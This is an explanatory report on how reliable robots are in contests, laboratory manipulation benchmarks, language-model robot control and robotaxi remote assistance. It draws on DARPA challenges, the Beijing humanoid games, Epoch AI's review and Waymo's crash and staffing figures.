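*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two best teams found 23 objects each and the two weakest found two each. CERBERUS won the tie because it scored its last point earlier. Its four ANYmals covered 1.7 kilometres in total. Each robot was operating for 31% to 69% of its time on the course, or about half overall. The rest of the time, the robots were either standing still or out of action, and the figures do not separate the two.

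CERBERUS's supervisor assigned each walking robot to a part of the course and let it explore for 5 to 13 minutes at a time before it turned back. He also drove another robot into position as a radio relay. But he spent most of the hour checking the robots' reports of objects, because the team could submit only 45. One ANYmal, whose gas alarm threshold was set too low, sent 30 reports in five minutes. The supervisor went 18 minutes without scoring while he dealt with these reports and the other robots. In the last seven minutes he stopped giving the robots new places to explore so that he could finish the reports. Four walking robots could keep one person fully occupied, even though they chose their own footsteps and routes.

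Several robots got stuck or dropped out:

- In a practice run, one of CERBERUS's three ANYmals caught a foot in a railway track. Its motors drew too much current as it tried to walk on, and it shut down.
- In the final, the team's drone explored the space above the starting area instead of the cave. A safety pilot landed it, and it did not fly again.
- Another team, CoSTAR, brought eight robots to the event. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that unexpected failures in the robots' locomotion systems disrupted its final run. The team blamed some of its other problems on having lost access to its laboratory during the pandemic.

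DARPA awarded points for objects found, whether or not the robots survived, so the scores do not show how often robots failed. A team could lose a robot late in the hour without losing points if the robot had already sent its reports.

A later study, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), adapted the contest to test what the supervisor contributes. It compared 16 search missions with and without an operator's help. Nearly all of the higher-risk events happened when the robots were on their own, because operators could not step in to prevent them or limit the damage. One operator noted that in some places a supervisor would not have known enough to protect a robot either. Still, the study gives reason to expect that unsupervised robots would fail more often than the robots in the contest did.

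### Half marathons and the robot games in Beijing

In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Operators guided the robots throughout, and all six finishers took more than two and a half hours (China Today, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, needed people to change its battery three times, so even the best robot could not have covered the distance alone.

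More than 100 teams entered the race a year later. A robot called Flash won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record, navigating by itself. This is a large improvement in speed and autonomy, but much weaker evidence about reliability. Even if Flash ran without a fault, 50 minutes would establish only that its mean time between failures (MTBF) is at least about 17 minutes. Flash was also the best of a large field, and we can't tell from its time how many of the other robots fell, stopped or relied on remote control.

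The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had 666 teams and 2,056 robots in 51 events, up from 280 teams and just over 500 robots the year before, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Wang and Dong (2025) reported that Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at the first Games in 21.5 seconds. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) gave a time of 8.64 seconds for the robot of the same name in 2026, which is faster than the human record of 9.58 seconds.

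Robots also failed at the same events. Euronews' *Beijing Robot Games* (2026) reports that Tiangong Omni won the 400 metres for smaller robots in 45.66 seconds, while others fell or stopped before the finish. Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026) describes a weightlifting robot that lost its balance and crashed into the judges' table. RTHK's *World Humanoid Robot Games dazzle fans in Beijing* (2026) mentions that many robots arrived with human operators.

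Obstacles slowed the robots far more than distance did. The team that won the smaller robots' 400 metres also won the 400-metre obstacle race the next day, but took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, more than five times as long. The developer Guo Yijie calls controlling the whole body in response to the surroundings the biggest challenge of that race (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Guo also regards falls as normal and says the team trains its robots to get up quickly. This ability may matter more for reliability than the sprint records, because a robot that can get up undamaged loses only a few seconds, whereas in 2015 a fall ended a humanoid's run unless people rescued it.

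Guo's team had improved its robots' hardware as well as their training since the 2025 half marathon, so better learning does not explain all of the progress. Heat remains a limit in long races, where engineers have to watch the temperature of the hip joints. A 100-metre sprint is too short to reveal this problem.

### Longer outdoor runs by four-legged robots

Four-legged robots have gone further on one charge. In November 2024, Raibo2, a robot from the South Korean university KAIST, ran a marathon in about 4 hours and 20 minutes without a battery change. If it had no failures, the run would show a mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least 1.4 hours on roads.

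On rougher ground, a robot that needed help as often as ANYmal did in the forest trials would need it about 700 times over the distance of a marathon. ANYmal mostly needed help finding a route, so deciding where to walk now seems to be a bigger obstacle for four-legged robots than walking itself.

### Walking compared with useful work

Unlike company videos, a contest gives every team the same course and makes failures public. This matters because robots often do worse outside their developers' labs. After the 2015 finals, Atkeson and colleagues wrote that researchers had produced many convincing videos, but most robots "performed poorly and often fell" when somebody else controlled the test.

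Contests are much easier than unattended work. In most of them, a run lasts an hour or less, and teams can repair their robots between rounds. At the Subterranean Challenge, four people had half an hour to prepare the robots before each run, and the team CERBERUS had tested its systems every week. Competitors also know the rules in advance. At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, most teams gave their robots only one plan for each task because they knew what sort of valve and door handle to expect, but a maintenance robot would encounter valves that nobody had described to it.

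Fast progress in running does not imply equally fast progress in practical work. Running suits reinforcement learning because a program can easily score speed and falls, and a simulator can reproduce a running track fairly well. It is harder to score a repair or to simulate a corroded bolt. According to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), 21 of the 51 events at the Beijing games were practical, including household, industrial and rescue tasks. But winning such an event only shows that a robot did better than its competitors, and all of them, including the winner, may have been too slow or unreliable for a paying customer.

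Results from the Florida institute IHMC measure progress in practical work more directly than a sprint does, because they involve tasks closer to factory work. IHMC came second in DARPA's 2015 contest with an Atlas robot that could do the eight tasks in an hour under close human control. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, goes through doors and sorts objects between several stations automatically, in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator. IHMC chose the newer tasks itself, while DARPA set those in 2015, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of test.

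## Laboratory tests of robots that handle objects

Nearly all maintenance depends on manipulation, the roboticists' term for handling objects. A robot that can only move around and look can find a leaking pump, but someone else has to repair it. Replacing a worn seal, for example, means undoing the bolts, pulling out the old seal, pressing in a new one without tearing it and tightening everything again.

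Handling objects is hard partly because they react when touched. Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A bag of screws slumps when a robot picks it up, a hose springs back, and a glass may break. The robot has to predict these reactions or notice them quickly enough to adjust.

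### How a camera image becomes a movement

Robots on assembly lines mostly repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Repairs vary, so a repair robot needs software that chooses movements to suit what it sees. Most leading developers now use a robot foundation model, a large model that they pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an early example from 2023. Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, controls a robot arm in a loop:

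1. A camera takes a picture of the scene.
2. The model receives the picture and a written instruction, such as an order to move a banana to the number 3.
3. The model outputs a few numbers that specify the next position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the arm.
4. Conventional software works out which joint angles will put the gripper there, and the motors move.
5. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop repeats.

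The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Later models such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, output motor commands for several kinds of robot. To teach a model a particular job, a person usually operates the robot remotely to do the job many times, and engineers then fine-tune the model on the recordings.

### Epoch AI's review

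In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed how well robots could do 14 tasks. For each task it assessed the best robot of any shape on success rate, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that the robot's training did not include. It left out robots that follow fixed scripts or have a person at the controls. It put each task into one of five categories.

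| Category | Meaning | Handling tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connect cables in a computer; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | None |
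| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled places | Sort packages; fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real in a few places | None | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet quality and safety standards | Pick and place varied items | Inspect underwater sites |

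All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the 11 handling tasks had. That task was picking items in warehouses, where operators can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably to the real world.

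The ratings probably make robots look better than they are, because each describes the best machine for one task and no single machine can do all the tasks. Much of the evidence also comes from companies' own demonstrations.

### Cables and furniture as stand-ins for repair

None of the 14 tasks is a repair, but two resemble repair work. In one of them, from Epoch AI, the robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case, and the computer must then start up. Replacing a part in a server or a control cabinet also requires reconnecting cables in a tight space.

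In early 2026 Epoch AI knew of no robot that had attempted the whole task, but robots had done easier versions of it. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL reported 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, which is more impressive because those cables twist and sag. However, the sockets in both cases were easy to reach. Even at 99% reliability per connector, a repair with 20 connectors would succeed on the first try only about 82% of the time.

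Assembling furniture tests tool use and planning. Epoch AI asks for a robot that can build a piece it has not trained on, taking at most four times as long as a person. In the closest attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held wooden planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Repair adds difficulties that neither task includes. A robot has to find out what is wrong and remove the old part before it can fit a new one, and the old part may be rusty, bent or covered in grease.

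### Short tasks and long ones

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, also show a large gap between simple and complex handling. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers two of them, RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench by early 2026, while the best team fully completed only 12.4% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K.

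RLBench gives a simulated robot arm short tasks, such as opening a drawer. BEHAVIOR-1K draws on 1,000 household activities in which a robot has to move around a home and handle several objects in turn. Both are simulations, so real dirt and worn-out motors cannot explain the low score on BEHAVIOR-1K, although Ticong presents the contrast as one between the laboratory and the living room.

The length of the activities could explain much of it. A robot with an 89.4% chance of success at each of 19 independent tasks would complete all 19 about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the steps in BEHAVIOR-1K are not RLBench tasks.

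Scores on other benchmarks have risen quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. The 12.4% score on BEHAVIOR-1K predates this jump, and the newest models may well score higher.

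### The robot "Olympics"

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks that he thought would challenge current robots, including using a key, peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Within about three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them with real robots. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots had an average success rate of 52% and got 72% of the way through a task on average.

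The company fine-tuned its π0.6 model separately for each task, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. For comparison, it also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. Pretraining on other robot tasks evidently helped a great deal with new ones, which is the main reason to think robots might one day learn a repair without years of preparation.

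The results are still far from dependable work. According to Understanding AI, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, with tasks such as hammering a nail and catching an egg, and by September nobody appeared to have announced solving any of them.

### General language models at the controls

The jump in the autumn of 2026 came mostly from general language models. Anthropic had found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a separate controller. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could specify the gripper's movements directly.

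*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in 2,100 simulated trials on 42 tasks, without fine-tuning it for robots. It succeeded in 22.5% of them, a higher average than any of the 40 specialised models on the same leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%.

GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks that required understanding more than accuracy. It arranged objects to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 5% for the best specialised model. It averaged 4% on precision tasks and never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which a specialised model did in 59% of trials. Like inserting tubes, repair work often depends more on accuracy than on understanding.

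In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of trials on real robots without practice, but in only 11.1% of simulated tasks that required exact alignment and coordinated turning.

*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6%. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2%. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

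Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

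GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. The last task looks most like factory work. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. So a robot that can fit a rigid part may still be unable to handle cloth or a crowded rack.

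### How much slowness matters

General models are also very slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to be paused for nearly three hours in total. Playground reports that on a set of especially hard tasks for real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

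A robot's slowness may matter less for maintenance than it seems. If a machine runs for 1,000 hours between failures and a person repairs it in one hour, its availability is 99.9%. If a robot takes ten hours to do the same repair, availability is still 99%. Slowness is a bigger problem when something moves during the job, such as a part on a conveyor or a leaking liquid. If the robot fails to make the repair, the machine stays out of service regardless of how fast the robot works.

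### New objects and past mistakes

A maintenance robot would often have to handle unfamiliar parts. At the time of its review, Epoch AI considered transferring skills to new objects and settings the main obstacle to useful robots, and it found good evidence of such transfer only for laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for example, had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

Robots now adapt to some kinds of change much more easily than others. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried the π0 model in workspaces that were new to it, they didn't have to calibrate the cameras or tune the model for them (Penn PAL Lab, *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*). Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that his company has basically solved changes of background, but he was less confident about changes in the object itself. A robot that has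 learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might be unable to open a backpack with buckles.

In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that can learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced another that can do so for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. But when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one example of each of 34 tasks, it did no better overall than without the examples.

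Learning from mistakes matters as much for unattended work, because nobody will be there to correct the robot. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra change its movements after an action went wrong, but they chose these cases as examples and did not measure how often the model did this.

A simulated contest in October 2026 tested what such corrections depend on. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese report, describes how the organisers withheld information from a model one piece at a time. With a record of its earlier actions, the model put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to estimate precisely how much the record helps. When the organisers instead stopped telling the model how far each movement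 had missed its target, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33.

Longer jobs require more memory. As of September 2026, Physical Intelligence's latest model could store a record of up to 15 minutes of its own work, according to Understanding AI, while rebuilding an engine takes hours.

Developers can also train a model on its own attempts between jobs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a version of its model that uses reinforcement learning to become faster and more successful at real tasks. Such training should help most with jobs a robot does often. Many serious faults are rare, so a robot would get little practice at repairing them.

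### Does dexterity require touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous through their current training. People handle things largely by feel. According to the technology writer Steve Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. These help a person notice a slip or judge a grip. A video of someone at work shows where their hands went but not what they felt. A model that learns from videos therefore lacks some of the information the person used, and Brooks thinks more videos will not supply it.

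In a talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for putting robots to work, because smartphones and electric scooters had made good cameras, motors and batteries cheap. But no consumer product has made good artificial skin cheap. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robot's fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

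Holson had expected robots to need force sensing for Olympic tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter. But in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said that Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensing and had learned from cameras and more demonstrations. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

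Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots had good enough hardware more than a decade ago but lacked intelligence, since they could clean a whole house if a person operated them remotely. If he is right, better training could make up for poor hands.

Both replies show that touch is less essential than Brooks's argument suggests, but not that robots can do without it. A 52% success rate shows that a robot can do the task with cameras, but leaves open whether cameras are enough to do it reliably. Hardware also limited Hausman's own company. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

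Touch probably matters most where a robot cannot see, as in much repair work. A hand inside a machine hides the bolt it is turning, and a camera can't show how tight the bolt is. In the tube test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra got around a blocked view by moving the camera on its other wrist, but still failed every trial. Zhou and colleagues found that the same model could use touch readings to correct its actions. Better sensors could therefore help existing models.

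### What demonstration videos hide

Few outsiders can try the latest robots, so people judge them by companies' videos. Newman warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, that the company may have set up the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and that editing can make a robot look faster and more reliable.

A video can also leave out the person controlling the robot. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event in October 2024, and according to Understanding AI, people were almost certainly operating them.

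Newman recommends asking which abilities a scene did not require. He starts with hands, which have to match human hands in strength, sensitivity and durability all at once. A robot also has to work out where to grip an object in a cluttered space and what it might knock over. It has to plan, change its plan if a bolt is stuck, and know things about the particular place, such as where people keep the supplies. A video of a robot tightening a clean bolt on an empty bench shows hardly any of these abilities.

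Uncut footage is better evidence than edited clips. Epoch AI gives weight to an hour-long video from the company Figure in which a humanoid robot sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and the video did not show it handling new types of package.

### From trials to months of work

Controlled tests are useful for finding what robots cannot do. If no model can load a dishwasher in a simulator, a company has little reason to expect one to rewire a control cabinet. Repeating the same test also gives a fair measure of progress, as with XDOF's two results.

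Like a run of hours without a failure, a perfect test score gives only a lower limit. If a robot succeeds in all of n independent trials, then

95% lower bound on its success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at fitting a part in ten out of ten trials, which establishes a success rate of at least 74%. Establishing a rate of 99.9% would take about 3,000 successes in a row. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials a day, enough to do this for one task in under a week, so testing capacity doesn't prevent such a result, at least for short tasks. Even at 99.9%, a robot that did 100 jobs a day would fail about 36 times a year.

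Unsafe movements damaged equipment when Zhang and colleagues tested real robots, which is partly why they relied mainly on simulation. In a laboratory, people replace whatever the robot breaks, but in a plant without people, that damage would add to the robot's work. Suppose a robot fixes a fault in half of its attempts and breaks something else in one attempt in ten. Fixing each fault then takes two attempts and causes 0.2 new faults on average, so the robot has to make 25% more repairs than if it broke nothing. If it broke something in half of its attempts, each repair would cause one new fault on average, and the robot would never catch up.

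Overheating limits humanoids in long races and is easy to miss in short handling trials. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system for teleoperating a whole humanoid and found that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, so they had to let it cool between tests.

Some of the longest runs in Epoch AI's review come from Dyna Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention. Dyna's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. These runs are long enough to measure a success rate precisely, but only for folding flat pieces of cloth that are nearly all alike.

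## Driverless cars and delivery robots, and the people who assist them

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have by far the largest record of any robots that work among the public. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides each week in February 2026, or about 190 miles and 19 rides per car per day. The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon took three years to cover 1,006 kilometres, a distance Waymo's fleet covers about every minute and a half.

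Waymo's fleet has grown since. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports a later recall of more than 3,800 of its robotaxis, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The estimate for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

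Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The human rate also leaves out freeway driving. The reduction varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco.

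Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US road safety body, also found a large difference (WFTV, *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans*, 2026). Their study covered roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's data are limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). On those roads, though, the robotaxis are very probably safer than human drivers.

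### Why a safe car can still depend on people

Crash statistics measure harm, so they leave out failures that don't cause a crash. If a robotaxi stops in the road and waits an hour for somebody to collect it, it has failed, because it can no longer take its passenger anywhere. But the failure won't appear in the statistics unless somebody runs into the car.

Safety and independence can conflict. Engineers can make a car safer by having it stop whenever its software is unsure, but it will then need help more often. Having it carry on instead reduces the need for help but risks more crashes. Waymo's cars average about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how far they go between requests for help.

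### How remote assistance works

In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. They use different names for it, but the process is much the same:

1. The vehicle's software meets a situation it can't interpret with confidence. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of an unusual road closure that one of Aurora's driverless lorries might meet. Waymo's cars also send requests in some ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed.
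2. The vehicle sends a request. Motional's cars first come to a safe stop and send a proposed plan along with it. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has qualified for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene. At the robotaxi company Zoox, agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car intends to do. For Waymo, the signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the US, and 250 milliseconds for an agent abroad.
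4. The agent answers. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean. For harder ones, the agent may approve the car's plan or suggest a path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.
5. The car's software checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case that Waymo's letter describes, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
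6. The agent goes back to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. At Waymo, an exchange usually lasts seconds.

If nobody answers, the car keeps driving itself or stays stopped while it keeps assessing the scene. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests for help before an agent replies. If the car can't resolve the problem or the connection fails, it looks for a safe place to stop. An Aurora lorry, for example, would pull off the freeway. Motional says in its letter that when remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send staff to it.

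The fallback therefore protects people on the road but does not get the car moving again. Without advisers, a robotaxi would drive until it reached a situation it could not handle, and then park.

Most of the companies say their agents cannot drive the cars, but Tesla says in its letter that, as a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and then drive it at up to 10. Tesla uses this teleoperation so that a stranded car need not wait for an emergency crew or company employee to move it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

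The car's check on human advice can also fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus while the bus had its stop sign out. The car had acted on incorrect information from a remote agent, although its software was supposed to reject unsafe advice.

### What the number of agents does and does not reveal

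In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, roughly half in the US and half in the Philippines. It had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent on duty. The agents together worked 11,760 hours a week (70 × 168), and the fleet drove about 340 miles and gave 34 rides for each of those hours.

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. That is about one employee for every ten cars. This still saves a lot of labour, since 3,000 ordinary taxis on the road at once would need 3,000 drivers.

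These figures do not reveal how often the cars need help. That also depends on how long agents spend on each request and how much of their time they spend waiting for one:

miles between requests = miles per agent-hour × hours per request / share of time busy

The table shows three possibilities, all of which fit 340 miles per agent-hour. The times and shares are invented for illustration.

| Time per request | Share of time busy | Requests per agent-hour | Miles between requests |
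|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 100% | 240 | 1.4 |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 30 | 11 |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 2 | 170 |

The results differ by a factor of 120. Agents are unlikely to be busy all the time, because a company that wants answers within seconds has to keep some people free. Some of the 70 also do other work, since Waymo's count includes its Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

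Not every request leads to an intervention. If the cars in the middle row resolved nine in ten of their own requests, they would need a person's answer only about once every 110 miles. Requests also vary widely in seriousness. A company may log a check on whether a passenger has left the back seat dirty as one request, the same as a car that cannot find its way past a fire engine.

The number of agents would be more informative if Waymo published it regularly, because a single figure from February 2026 cannot show a trend. If the fleet doubled and the same 70 people could still respond just as quickly, the cars would probably need less human time per mile.

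### The missing intervention rate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, including how often their vehicles used remote assistance per mile or per trip, and how often it changed what the vehicle did. Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose the rate of remote assistance.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging the cars, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that companies define these measures differently, so comparing them could mislead people, and that past rates don't predict future ones because the technology changes so fast. Nuro said that publishing operational details could create security risks.

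Definitions do matter, because a company that logs every cleanliness check would look far worse than one that logs only suggested paths. A company could address this by publishing its definition along with its rate. It could also report its own rate over time under one definition, as the STRANDS researchers did with the length of their robots' runs. The data exist, since Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

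The trends the companies disclosed are hard to interpret. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen "materially" but gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The company credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which is plausible, but the share would also have fallen if the number of interactions about obstacles had stayed constant while other interactions grew enough.

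Markey is a critic of the industry, and his office sometimes reads the letters harshly. The cars pull over when they lose contact with their advisers. His office treats this as evidence that the cars rely on advisers, while the companies present it as evidence that the cars are safe without them. Both are right, because the cars can stop safely without a person but sometimes need one to continue.

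The office also criticises the delay in the connection. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. A delay of that length matters much less when a person is giving advice, such as choosing between two lanes for a stationary car. No research or federal standard has established what delay is safe for remote advice.

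### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control of a test vehicle because of a technical failure or another concern. The public record of these disengagements looks like an intervention rate. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

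Miles per disengagement is a poor measure for comparing companies. Companies test on different roads, and one that spends the year on hard junctions will look worse than one that drives around quiet suburbs. Safety drivers differ in how soon they take over, as with the single driver in the San Diego mail cart trial. Companies also test unfinished software to find its faults, so many disengagements may result from ambitious testing.

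The reports also omit most of the relevant driving. They cover vehicles under testing permits, while Waymo's commercial fleet drives 9 million miles in little more than two weeks. When a car has no safety driver, nobody on board can disengage the self-driving system. A problem that might have caused a disengagement would instead lead to a request for remote help, a stop or a crash, and only crashes have a detailed public record. As companies remove safety drivers, the public therefore learns less about how often the cars need help.

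### The San Francisco power cut

In the blackout of 20 December 2025, described earlier, some of Waymo's cars were left waiting in the road because requests for advice had backed up. This was a common-cause failure that began outside the cars, with the power cut.

The problem was probably that requests arrived in bunches, took much longer than usual, or needed agents with a particular qualification, rather than that there were too many in total. If all of the 7,000 or so crossings of dark traffic signals that day had led to a request, and each had taken an agent 30 seconds, answering them would have taken 58 hours of work. The 70 agents Waymo had on duty two months later could have done that in less than an hour.

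A queue can grow quickly in such conditions. Suppose that 20 agents are qualified to answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another five minutes. On an ordinary day with half as many requests, 30 a minute, the same agents would have time to spare and cars would wait only seconds.

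Waiting cars can also create more requests, because a robotaxi stuck at a junction is an unusual obstacle that the next one may need advice to get past. Some of the cars blocked each other during the blackout.

In its account of the blackout, Waymo said the confirmation requests were a precaution from the early days of its service, when the fleet was smaller. It announced an update that would give all its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights had lost power. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a flood could still lead hundreds of cars to send requests about a different problem at once.

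Companies can also prepare by keeping staff in reserve or running fewer cars. Waymo has four assistance centres and can move work between them if one fails. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and will call in more agents or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Taking cars off the road is a sensible way to protect the public, but it means the number of available helpers limits how many robots can work.

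### Construction zones on freeways

In the blackout, Waymo's cars stopped because they were too unsure. On freeways, some of them drove into places where they should have stopped.

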